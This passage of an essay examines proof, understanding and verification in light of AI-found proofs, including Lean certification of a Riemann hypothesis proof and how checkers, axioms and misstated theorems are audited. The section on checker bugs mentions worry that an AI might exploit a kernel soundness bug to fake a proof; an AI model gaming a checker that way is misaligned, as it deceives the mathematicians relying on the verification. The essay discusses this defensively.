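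Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, propose instead that understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing its plan. They take this idea of a plan from Michael Bratman's theory of how agents act on intentions. The plan of the pairing proof is to turn a long addition into a multiplication. This requires equal terms, which the proof gets by adding a reversed copy of the list, and halving at the end undoes the copying. A reader who sees this can say what each step is for. A reader of Zagier's proof can follow the steps but doesn't learn the purpose of the first rule.

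But the proof by running total also has a plan, which is to keep adding, and everybody understands it completely. So a person can understand a proof perfectly and still not see why the theorem is true. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) lists understanding proofs, theorems, definitions and whole theories as separate topics in the philosophical literature, and this example is a good reason to keep them separate.

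Two older accounts deal more directly with why a theorem is true. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that a proof explains a theorem if it depends on a characterizing property, one that distinguishes the theorem's subject from related things. If that property changes, the same argument should produce a different theorem to match. In the pairing proof, the property is that the numbers rise in equal steps. The argument still works with a different starting point or step, and it shows that the sum of any evenly spaced list is half the number of terms times the sum of the first and last terms. The proof by induction does worse on this test, because someone has to know the new formula before they can check it. Steiner used the original sum as one of his examples.

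Philip Kitcher considers mathematics as a whole and holds that an argument explains if it belongs to the set of argument patterns that derives the most results from the fewest patterns. The pairing proof does well because one pattern covers every evenly spaced list. The running total covers every finite list of numbers, including the squares, so it might seem to unify more, but Kitcher can reply that the patterns must also be stringent, which "just calculate it" is not. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu pressed a more serious version of this objection in 2008. In one part of geometry, a single mechanical procedure can settle every statement of a certain type, but the specialist whose work they studied preferred other proofs. An AI that could prove anything would be the extreme case, because "ask the AI" would be a single pattern that covered all of mathematics without explaining any of it.

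None of the four accounts fits every example, and philosophers may be wrong to assume there is an agreed set of examples. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, review surveys in which mathematicians disagreed about the qualities of proofs. In one, 112 mathematicians rated the beauty of a short proof from a collection of famously beautiful ones, and a majority put it below the midpoint of the scale. In another, 29 of 109 mathematicians judged an undergraduate-level proof valid and 80 judged it invalid. If experts disagree about validity, they will probably disagree at least as much about which proofs are explanatory.

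But all four accounts agree on premise 2. A reader can confirm that every step of a proof is correct without reconstructing its plan or being able to adapt the argument, and confirming it gives the reader no reason to expect the proof to explain anything.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians first argued about this at length in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem, which had been conjectured in the 1850s. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions that share a border have the same colour.

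The strategy is quite easy to follow. If some map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that any such smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They then showed, for each arrangement, that a map containing it could not be the smallest. The idea is to shrink the arrangement, colour the smaller map with four colours, and extend the colouring to the original. A computer had to check this for every arrangement, which took about 1,200 hours.

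Michael Harris writes in Boston Review that no one seriously doubted the arguments behind the computer's calculations. The objections were about understanding. The British mathematician Frank Bonsall considered personal understanding the essential element of a proof, and thought such understanding impossible "if part of the argument is hidden away in a box". Thurston likewise saw the controversy as a sign that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true.

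The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko drew a more radical conclusion in 1979. He held that proofs had traditionally been convincing to mathematicians, formalizable, and surveyable. A proof is surveyable if a person can take in and check the whole of it. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof. Mathematicians accepted it because they had evidence that the machine and its program were reliable, the same kind of evidence that physicists have for their instruments. So either the theorem had no proof or, as Tymoczko thought, mathematicians had changed what they meant by "proof".

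Tymoczko used a story about mathematicians on Mars to explain what happens when a proof relies on a computer. One of the Martians, a genius named Simon, proves many important theorems in the usual way. Later he announces results without any argument that the others can follow, and they trust him so much that "Simon says" becomes an acceptable step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that "the computer says" had the same form. In his view, people on Earth had better reasons to trust their computers than the Martians had to trust Simon, but they were still trusting an authority.

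Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability matters for checking whether something is a proof but is not part of what makes it one. Longer proofs may require new methods of checking, but the meaning of "proof" can stay the same. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker also replied that year that mathematicians had always depended on empirical evidence. Even someone adding the numbers from 1 to 100 by hand trusts their memory and pencil marks at each step, and would be wise to trust a good computer more.

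These replies seem right about the word "proof". Mathematicians now call the four-colour theorem a theorem without qualification. Georges Gonthier later wrote a formal proof of it, so a mistake in the original program would matter much less, though how much a proof checker can establish is a separate question. But the replies don't answer Bonsall, because a person may want to survey a proof to understand it as well as to check it, and a computer can take over only the checking. Gonthier's proof is no easier to understand than Appel and Haken's.

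Some true statements may have no short, illuminating proof. If the four-colour theorem is one of them, a mathematician who insists on understanding why it is true will be disappointed however long they look. They can still understand the proof's strategy and know exactly which part of the argument is a long calculation. In *Varieties of mathematical understanding*, Avigad (2023) discusses four newer results in discrete geometry that rely on computation, and contrasts the computational understanding they provide with the conceptual understanding that many mathematicians want. He leaves open whether the two can be reconciled.

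### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

Half a century later, the Riemann hypothesis prompted a stronger version of Tymoczko's argument. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, meaning that mathematicians should be able to grasp its ideas and communicate them to each other. On their account, a proof is meant to let people believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, since they can in principle check the proof themselves. Someone who hears that Lean has accepted millions of unread lines has excellent evidence that the theorem is true, but they are trusting Lean much as the Martians trusted Simon.

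An obvious objection is that this redefines the word "proof". The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a proof by Hilbert's definition, whether or not anyone reads it. Nesterov points out that mathematicians adopted this definition quickly and liked to boast that it made their subject uniquely objective. He calls the boast "a convenient lie", since to his knowledge no one has submitted a paper written in Hilbert's system. Mathematicians who relied on the definition for prestige can't easily justify dropping it now that a machine has satisfied it. De Toffoli and Duede can fairly answer that their usage is older, because for most of history nobody could prove a new theorem without understanding the ideas that made it true.

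Their definition has difficulties apart from its novelty. If intelligibility is part of being a proof, then a text that nobody understands can later become a proof, without any change to the text, once somebody works out what it means. It is also unclear who has to find it intelligible. Parts of Thurston's own proof were intelligible to topologists but not yet to analysts. The appeal to checking "in principle" doesn't help either, because each line of a formal proof is elementary, so a person with several lifetimes could in principle check all of it.

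Most of the disagreement disappears if both sides stop using the word "proof". They can then agree that a correct formal derivation of the Riemann hypothesis existed as soon as Lean accepted it, and that an account of its ideas that mathematicians could follow and teach was a further achievement. But people outside philosophy will go on saying that AI proved the hypothesis, so it is simpler to call the derivation a proof and argue about what it is worth.

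Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof's epistemic value, by which they mean whatever makes it suitable for the purposes that proofs serve in mathematical practice. They reject what philosophers call the Standard View, on which an ordinary written proof is good because it corresponds to a formal one that somebody could in principle write out. They argue that logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already found convincing, so the fact that good arguments can usually be formalized shows that the logicians succeeded but does not explain what made the arguments good.

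An earlier episode in the history of the four-colour theorem supports the "not necessary" half. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years until Percy Heawood found the mistake. Kempe's proof still contained the basic ideas that Appel and Haken later used. A student in 1900 would have learned more from it than from only being told that the theorem was true.

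For the other half, Weatherall and Wolfson draw on a 1999 thought experiment in which Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that instantly says whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought it would be a disaster, because mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while searching for proofs, and with an oracle they would stop searching. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) adds that Rav's account explains why mathematicians look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true. It would be strange to spend years on a second proof if the first had already provided everything of value.

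Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that the mere generation of correct proofs "is not, in itself, a contribution to mathematics". On this view, a formal proof that no one has read has contributed nothing yet. This seems too strong, as does Bessis's similar claim about unintelligible proofs. Many papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a formal proof of it would remove that assumption even if no one had read the proof. An AI system also differs from Rav's oracle because it produces a proof along with the verdict, and the proof may contain methods that someone can extract. Weatherall and Wolfson's view is more convincing as a claim about what remains to be done after Lean accepts a proof.

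### One aim or several

The Fields medallists' declaration of 11 September relies on a claim about the past as well as one about values. Tao and the other medallists wrote that famous problems used to serve as landmarks, because a solution was a sure sign that someone had new ideas. Other mathematicians would then digest those ideas and, ideally, put them in a textbook. AI companies can now produce the solution without any of this, so the medallists object to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, and warn that mass-producing true/false statements "could destroy fertile ground". The medallists' declaration came a few months after the broader Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, and had more than 7,200 signatories by 16 September.

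The claim about the past is plausible. Exam marks are a much less reliable sign of learning if someone else can sit the exam for the student. But something that no longer works as a sign may still have had value of its own. Some people wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, or whether a fluid's speed could become infinite, and now they know.

Gowers declined to sign partly because he is one of the mathematicians who care about solving problems for its own sake, and he read the letter as saying that this temperament is wrong. He agrees with the medallists that people learn from working on problems, whether or not they solve them, and gives an example from when he was about 11. Trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, he wrote out the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 and took the differences between neighbours, which gave 7, 19, 37, 61. The differences of those are 12, 18, 24, which rise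 by 6 each time. He found by experiment that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant, 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n. He didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but when teachers later covered the topic, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have, as a by-product of having wanted the answer. If everyone had to treat problems only as a means to understanding, fewer people might try hard enough to learn anything from them.

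Other people want truths mainly for use. In his reply in Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen compares mathematics to navigation. Finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific problem with large rewards for solving it. Satellites now do it for people with no expertise, and hardly anyone minds. He adds that mathematicians who think mathematical truths exist independently of people should welcome a machine that finds them.

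The comparison with longitude works well for theorems whose answer someone needs in order to do something else, as a sailor needs to know their position to navigate. It works less well for much of pure mathematics. Most number theorists already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so they were less interested in learning that it was true than in learning why.

The medallists don't dismiss usefulness either. Their declaration says that modern science and technology rest on mathematical tools, and describes ideas that become tools for the whole population after decades or centuries. They differ from Nguyen mainly about how theorems become useful. They think this requires people who understand the ideas. Whether it still does is a factual question, which a statement of values can't settle.

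Mathematicians' testimony doesn't show that mathematics has a single aim. Harris found the word "understand" in the summaries of nine out of ten grant proposals from his department to America's National Science Foundation, although applicants have reasons to choose respectable words. Hanna and Larvor observe that scholars often quote Thurston's essay as a neutral description of mathematics, when he wrote it to defend his own way of working against a serious accusation. They compare him with Vladimir Voevodsky, another Fields medallist, who used a proof assistant in his later work because he wanted to stop worrying about mistakes. Voevodsky also cared about understanding, but he valued certainty for its own sake.

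The declaration therefore states Premise 1 too strongly. The premise should be that human understanding is one of the main aims of mathematics, and for many pure mathematicians the most important one. This weaker premise still implies that a machine that only produces correct proofs leaves something important undone, but it doesn't imply that people who want theorems for other purposes are making a mistake.

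### Why "human" understanding

M. Levent Doğan, Thurston and the medallists all agree that understanding matters, and a machine's designers might agree too. So the word "human" in premise 1 needs its own defence, and the philosophical accounts provide very little of one. Steiner and Kitcher describe proofs and patterns of argument without mentioning a reader. Anyone or anything might have the abilities Avigad describes. Current AI systems can easily adapt the pairing proof to odd numbers and explain why it fails for squares, so on Avigad's account they understand it, at least to some degree. How well they understand the proofs of 2026 would have to be tested.

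Hamami and Morris's account leaves more room for doubt, because it relies on a theory of how agents with intentions plan, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions. But if reconstructing a plan only means being able to say what each step is for and why the author took it, a machine might have that ability too.

Some people would say that machines only seem to understand. Park writes that a system can produce a proof without any "inner conceptual horizon" in which it sees mathematical objects as parts of a single landscape. He may be right, but if this inner view makes no difference to what the system can explain or prove, no one can test for it, and an engineer or a student would have no reason to care. Tanya Klowden and Terence Tao (2026) anticipate a similar problem in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*. In March they still thought that the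 ability to explain and defend a proof coherently could distinguish people from AI. They asked whether, if AI passed that test too, people would change the criterion again, as they had with chess and conversation.

It is safer to defend the word "understanding" without denying that machines could understand. Even if an AI understood the Riemann hypothesis perfectly, the people who wanted to understand it would understand it no better, as with Bessis's robots and the gym. Peter Scholze, one of the medallists, makes a related comparison in *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications (IMA). He says that mathematical ideas, like children, need years of nurturing. He develops his own without AI, just as he would not want AI to educate his children, and his objection does not depend on AI doing either badly.

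Thurston suggested, half seriously, that mathematicians are "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics", and that mathematics includes whatever they study. This makes premise 1 true by definition, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts it. Someone who cares that mathematics is understood, but not by whom, could accept everything in his essay about derivatives and foliations and still be content with a universe in which only machines understood mathematics. That view is consistent, but few people who have enjoyed seeing why the columns all add up to 101 would find it satisfying.

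## What a proof checker settles and what people still have to check

People want to know that a proof is correct before they spend months trying to understand it. Premise 3 leaves this check to "someone". Computers did almost all of the checking of Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and finished about a day after he released it.

### Certifying the Riemann proof

Alpöge's proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines in 175,187 files. A claim that Lean has checked such a library can mean less than it seems to. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had explained why eight days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Four questions need answers, especially if AI wrote the code: whether the formal statement matches the theorem mathematicians have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not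 another, and whether the proof is valid. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities answered yes to all four.

The first question was the easiest in this case because Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted definition of the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (KIberblick, 2026) points out that Alpöge therefore could not word the statement to suit his proof.

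Compiling a library of this size, with the kernel checking every expanded step, can take a very powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Nobody has to trust Anthropic's computers for the Riemann library, because dozens of people compiled it and all got the same export file, which contains only the fully expanded proof. Andrew Sutherland kept a timed record of his checks at MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and his copy had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release.

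A Lean file that compiles may still not prove its theorem, because its author can add axioms. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and for Alpöge's theorem Sutherland found only the three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an object from any nonempty collection, and the third lets it treat equivalent objects as equal.

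A theorem's name doesn't guarantee what it states either, since code somewhere in the seventeen million lines could change what a familiar name means. So members of the community wrote a short separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library matches that statement exactly. People had built one of the programs, Comparator, in preparation for such an occasion. In a December 2025 discussion in Lean's Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute asked for it to be tested hard "so it is ready when it is actually needed".

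Finally, several other checkers went through the export file from the beginning. The file contains only data, so malicious code in the original library could not interfere with them. A checker called nanoda, written in the programming language Rust, took 28 minutes on a large machine. Another, con-leche, accepted all 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in just over three minutes. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Lean's own kernel had replayed every file separately by that evening but was still checking the export. It had finished by the time the communities published their statement the next afternoon.

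Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool that uses the same family of models that found the proof, so it matters that other people can repeat his checks. He published the files and the commands, and anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can rerun the main ones.

### Reading the statement

A proof checker can't determine whether a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis matches what mathematicians mean by it. Buzzard gives an example of how easily a formal statement can be wrong. Suppose someone writes in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

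Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but a sound kernel will never accept a proof of it. False misstatements are therefore fairly harmless, since a completed proof rules them out. The dangerous misstatements are true ones that are much weaker than the real theorem.

Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates both kinds. With each condition on its own line and a translation beside it, it looks like this:

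```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                            -- for every complex number s,
    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)            -- if zeta is zero at s,
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))   -- and s is not -2, -4, -6 and so on,
    (_ : s ≠ 1),                       -- and s is not 1,
    s.re = 1 / 2                       -- then the real part of s is 1/2
```

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the conditions one at a time and uses Lean to prove the effect of each removal. Without the condition about negative even numbers, the statement is false, because the zeta function is zero at −2, whose real part is not ½. Mathematicians call the zeros at negative even numbers trivial and have always excluded them.

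The condition that s is not 1 comes from how Lean handles functions. The zeta function has no value at 1, where it goes to infinity, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction divides by 1 − s, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so zeta gets an arbitrary value of about −0.977 at 1. David Loeffler left the condition out when he first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Since the value is not 0, the condition makes no difference.

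Changing "s ≠ 1" to "s = 1" is a smaller edit but does much more damage. The statement then covers only zeros of the zeta function that equal 1. There are none, so the statement is true wherever the function's zeros lie. A student could prove it in a few lines, every kernel would accept the proof, and the theorem could still be named "RiemannHypothesis".

| Change to the statement | Result | Could a proof pass the checkers? |
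|---|---|---|
| Drop the condition on negative even numbers | False | No |
| Drop "s ≠ 1" | Equivalent to the original | Yes, and it would be a real proof |
| Replace "s ≠ 1" with "s = 1" | True but empty | Yes, and it would prove nothing of interest |

The comparison with Mathlib's own definition would have revealed the empty version at once. But Alpöge's release proves five theorems, and only the first uses Mathlib's statement word for word. The second makes the same claim in the release's own wording, and Lean confirms that the two are equivalent. The other three concern Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and used to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. The definitions of these functions come from Mathlib, but the three statements about them are the release's own. The communities' certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis but not these three statements.

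These statements need the same careful reading. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is greater than 0 and less than 1. If they also covered zeros whose real part is exactly 0, both would be false. For example, one Dirichlet L-function is the zeta function multiplied by 1 − 2⁻ˢ. This factor is zero at s = 0 and at evenly spaced points directly above and below it. All of these points have real part 0, not ½.

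The five statements take up about twenty lines, but the words in them depend on definitions deeper in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they built that part of the library and used it to prove Dirichlet's theorem that primes turn up infinitely often in sequences like the one above. This is good evidence that the definitions are right, because the proof would probably have failed if the definition of an L-function were badly wrong. A small gap remains because a shorter version of the Riemann proof, released on 25 November, uses a different version of Mathlib, and Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland as saying that nobody had formally checked that the two versions of the statement are equivalent.

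For other theorems, people have far more definitions to check. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is formalized correctly is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. That is reasonable, because a proof rules out definitions that make the statement false, as it does with the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem. A proof gives less protection against definitions that make the theorem too easy.

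### Bugs in the checkers

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. The serious kind is a soundness bug, which makes the kernel accept a step that does not follow. Anything follows from a contradiction, so one such bug could be enough to "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines. Lean's kernel was found to have a soundness bug in 2026.

Joachim Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that for years people had found very few of these bugs. Then AI models became very good at finding them, and discoveries briefly spiked, both in Lean's kernel and in other checkers and proof assistants. Some people began to worry that an AI told to prove a theorem might look for a bug to exploit if it could not find a proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless someone had asked it to.

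The usual protection is to keep the kernel small enough for people to inspect, and to run several kernels by different programmers. A bad proof then gets through only if every kernel wrongly accepts it. By December the Lean community had collected 36 checkers. But separate programs can share a mistake if it lies in the logic they all implement. Most mathematicians learn their foundations in set theory, whereas Lean uses type theory, which avoids the old paradoxes about sets in a different way. Thomas Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version of the type theory would therefore produce a contradiction in the stronger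 set theory.

Breitner wrote the checker con-leche to provide a guarantee about the program as well as the logic. It comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided that set theory is consistent. A second checker, con-ron, has a similar guarantee, and both accepted the Riemann proof.

A sceptic can rightly object that someone must check the proof about con-leche, then whatever checks that proof, and so on without end. No chain of checkers ends in one that needs no trust, and set theory cannot prove its own consistency. But human refereeing has the same problem, since nobody certifies the referees, who also make mistakes when they are tired. The useful question is how much doubt is left. A mistake in the Riemann proof would have to get past several kernels by different authors and two programs with their own correctness proofs. The doubt can also shrink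 over time. If someone finds another bug, they can repair the checker and rerun it on the same file, whereas an editor who learns that a referee was careless has to find another person with months to spare.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a few hours before the Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate, objects that no mathematician can confirm "with full certainty" that the proof is correct. That is true, but the same objection would rule out most long proofs by people. The association's argument that nobody can answer for a document nobody understands has more force. The communities did take responsibility for the claim that the theorem is true, and would be deeply embarrassed if it were not, but they did not offer to answer questions about why it is true.

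### Proofs without a formal version

Most mathematics still has no such protection. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used per result at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, far less time than a journal needs to referee one. By Buzzard's count, around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which left about 400 without any. OpenAI warned in its notes on the release, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

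OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean's kernel catches this kind of error, but none of the three papers had Lean code. Five weeks later Buzzard still mentioned only three retractions. This could mean that the other papers were reliable, or that few people had read them closely.

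Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from section 5. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always stated the main theorem, and it had published the code it had and promised more. By 12 November, nobody had yet checked many of the papers against all four of Buzzard's questions, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

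The number of papers without formal proofs may fall quickly, because AI can now translate ordinary proofs into Lean. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, reports that its formal proof took about 20 years of human work and came to 500,000 lines. Anthropic's system produced the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Individual mathematicians can also use AI to formalize their proofs. Mitchell Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, formally verifies his own papers and gives instructions for any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model.

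Until someone formalizes a paper, an easier option is to ask an AI model to look for mistakes in it. Models can find real errors, but agreement among several models is weaker evidence than agreement among several kernels. A kernel checks complete logical steps by fixed rules, while a model reads the same ordinary prose as a human referee and has to judge whether each gap is harmless. Models also learn from much of the same material, so they may well accept the same bad argument.

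Suppose that each model misses 10% of errors. If the models miss errors independently, two models will both miss only 1%. But if 5% of errors are of a kind that no current model can detect, and the models miss the rest independently, two models together will miss a little over 5%, and a hundred will still miss 5%. These figures are invented, but a shared blind spot always sets a limit of this kind. Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem stood for 11 years, which suggests that human referees share blind spots too.

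Models also raise false alarms. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage received several AI analyses alleging serious errors in a long manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis. He or she did not take them seriously at first sight, because ChatGPT often treats an easily fixable slip as a major objection (*Initial Thoughts on RH*, 2026).

*The Music of the Primes*, a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, shows how slow checking by hand can be. In it, Masullo sets out to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers many functions besides zeta. He began the work about 12 years ago as a graduate student at Stanford and used no AI. His former adviser Brian Conrad, a leading number theorist, had been studying the manuscript closely for months when Alpöge announced his proof. The same day, Ravi Vakil (2026), president of the American Mathematical Society, released the draft in *Hurried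 Announcement* and wrote that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text, and to announce the result after enough people had checked it.

Eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had already reported errors, according to Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026). The Chinese news agency 财联社 gives the fullest account of what they found in *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026). Mathematicians who had read the draft with the help of AI questioned a key calculation and said another inference did not hold. The part meant to reach the final conclusion was only a placeholder that neither stated nor proved the central theorem. Masullo said that the mathematics was complete and only the writing remained, but that he knew the draft contained many errors and was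 not fit to circulate. As of 25 November, Conrad said the draft was undergoing major revision.

After 12 years of writing and months of expert reading, nobody could say whether the argument in Masullo's draft worked, while strangers could settle in a day whether a proof about 17 million lines long was correct. It would be unfair to treat this as a contest, since Alpöge chose when to publish and Masullo did not. The draft may also contain valuable ideas even if the proof fails.

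Conrad thought it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Expecting authors to understand their proofs was sensible when every proof was written for people, because an author's understanding was the first check on the argument. Persiflage disagreed, and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. If correctness is the only concern, Persiflage is right, since the kernels' check did not depend on Alpöge's understanding.

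### How much checking is left

If a theorem has a formal proof, people no longer need to check the steps. They still need to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, and make sure that enough independent checkers have accepted the proof. At 100 lines of Lean an hour, a generous estimate for a careful reader, the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof would take 170,000 hours, or 85 years of full-time work. The 5,600 lines of definitions for the classification of finite simple groups would take 56 hours, and the twenty lines for the Riemann hypothesis would take minutes, given that experts have already vetted Mathlib. Once a definition is in a trusted library, nobody has to check it again, so the work shrinks as libraries grow. The verification half of premise 3 is therefore true, but it describes a small and decreasing amount of work.

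Machines could probably do much of this job too. Artificial Wasteland says that no machine can check whether the twenty lines mean what mathematicians mean. That is true of a proof checker, which can only compare one formal statement with another, because what mathematicians mean is not written in Lean. But people have no special access to the meaning either. They read the code, recall the textbook definition, and compare the two on cases they know. An AI model can do all of this, as Daniel Litt expected. It can also turn many of the tests into theorems, like the ones about what happens when a condition disappears, so that nobody has to trust its judgement about them. Human experts can get this wrong too, and Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis had a gap that other people noticed.

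A model's reading would still be a judgement. If one model writes a statement and a closely related model checks it, both may make the same mistake, so it would be unwise to rely on that approval. For famous theorems, a few hours of an expert's time is a small effort to guard against such mistakes, and mathematicians will probably want to keep checking the statements themselves.

People still have authority over what their own mathematical statements mean. If a model's interpretation of "the Riemann hypothesis" differed from that of the world's number theorists, the number theorists would be right, because the phrase means whatever they use it to mean. The model's judgment about whether a piece of code expresses that meaning could still be correct. People's authority also covers only statements they already have in mind. If an AI system invents new concepts and proves a theorem about them,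 its code has no earlier human meaning to match, and readers will have to learn the concepts to understand the theorem.

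## How machine-found proofs were made intelligible

A proof checker can accept a proof without anyone learning what is in it, and under premise 3 someone must then digest it. Four of the AI results of 2026 are a good test of this because they took such different forms: an arrangement of points, a set of formulas, an algorithm and a library of code.

### Points in the plane

The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly 1 apart. A large square grid with neighbouring points 1 apart has almost 2n such pairs, because each point inside the grid has four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

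A finer grid gives more pairs at distance 1. Suppose neighbouring points are 1/√65 apart. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², two points are at distance 1 if one lies 1 step across and 8 steps up from the other, or 4 across and 7 up, or any variant with the directions swapped or reversed. Each point has 16 partners, so there are almost 8n pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give still more pairs, but the gain is slow, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He proposed that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where the o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows.

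OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. It used ideas from algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers. In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Moradifam (2026) contrasts this with earlier collaborations, in which AI contributed much less to the discovery. People then checked, digested and presented the result. Timothy Gowers, the combinatorialist Noga Alon and others simplified the argument and put it in context.

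Someone who knows the grid can see roughly why number theory helps, since sums of two squares already determine how many partners each point has. The new finding was that other number systems could beat the grid by a fixed power of n. This largely matches the digestion described in premise 3, but the conditions were unusually good because the problem was famous and some of the best people in the field were willing to spend time on it.

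### A set of formulas and an algorithm

The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to 1939, was that if a map given by polynomials stretches area or volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then some polynomial map undoes it. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) shifts each point sideways by the square of its height. This bends shapes but never changes their area, and the polynomial map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it.

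A counterexample to the conjecture is a list of polynomials, and it takes little work to check. One step is to calculate the stretching factor, which is a determinant, and confirm that it is constant. The other is to confirm that the polynomials send two different points to the same place, so the map they define has no inverse. Computer algebra software does this quickly, and anyone who follows the calculation has a complete proof that the conjecture is false.

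Readers may still have no idea where the polynomials came from, as with the first rule in Zagier's proof about sums of two squares. Mathematicians had searched for 87 years when Levent Alpöge presented the counterexample he had found with Claude on 19 July. Within 12 days, Terence Tao had begun to explain it in a blog post. Some counterexamples belong to a family that a theory explains, while others may simply be lucky combinations of terms, with little to explain.

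The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which n switches must be set to true or false so that every condition in a list of short conditions holds. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about a trillion for 40 switches. Before 2026, researchers had reduced the base of this exponential from 2 to about 1.31. According to the hypothesis, the base can never be reduced below some number greater than 1. OpenAI refuted this in October with an algorithm that is faster than any such exponential once n is large enough, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

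Readable accounts of this proof appeared almost at once, which is the best evidence against Tao's expectation that verified proofs would pile up without them. But many computer scientists cared about the hypothesis, and most theorems have no such audience. Nobody had volunteered to check many of the AI proofs on the Erdős problems website, let alone simplify them.

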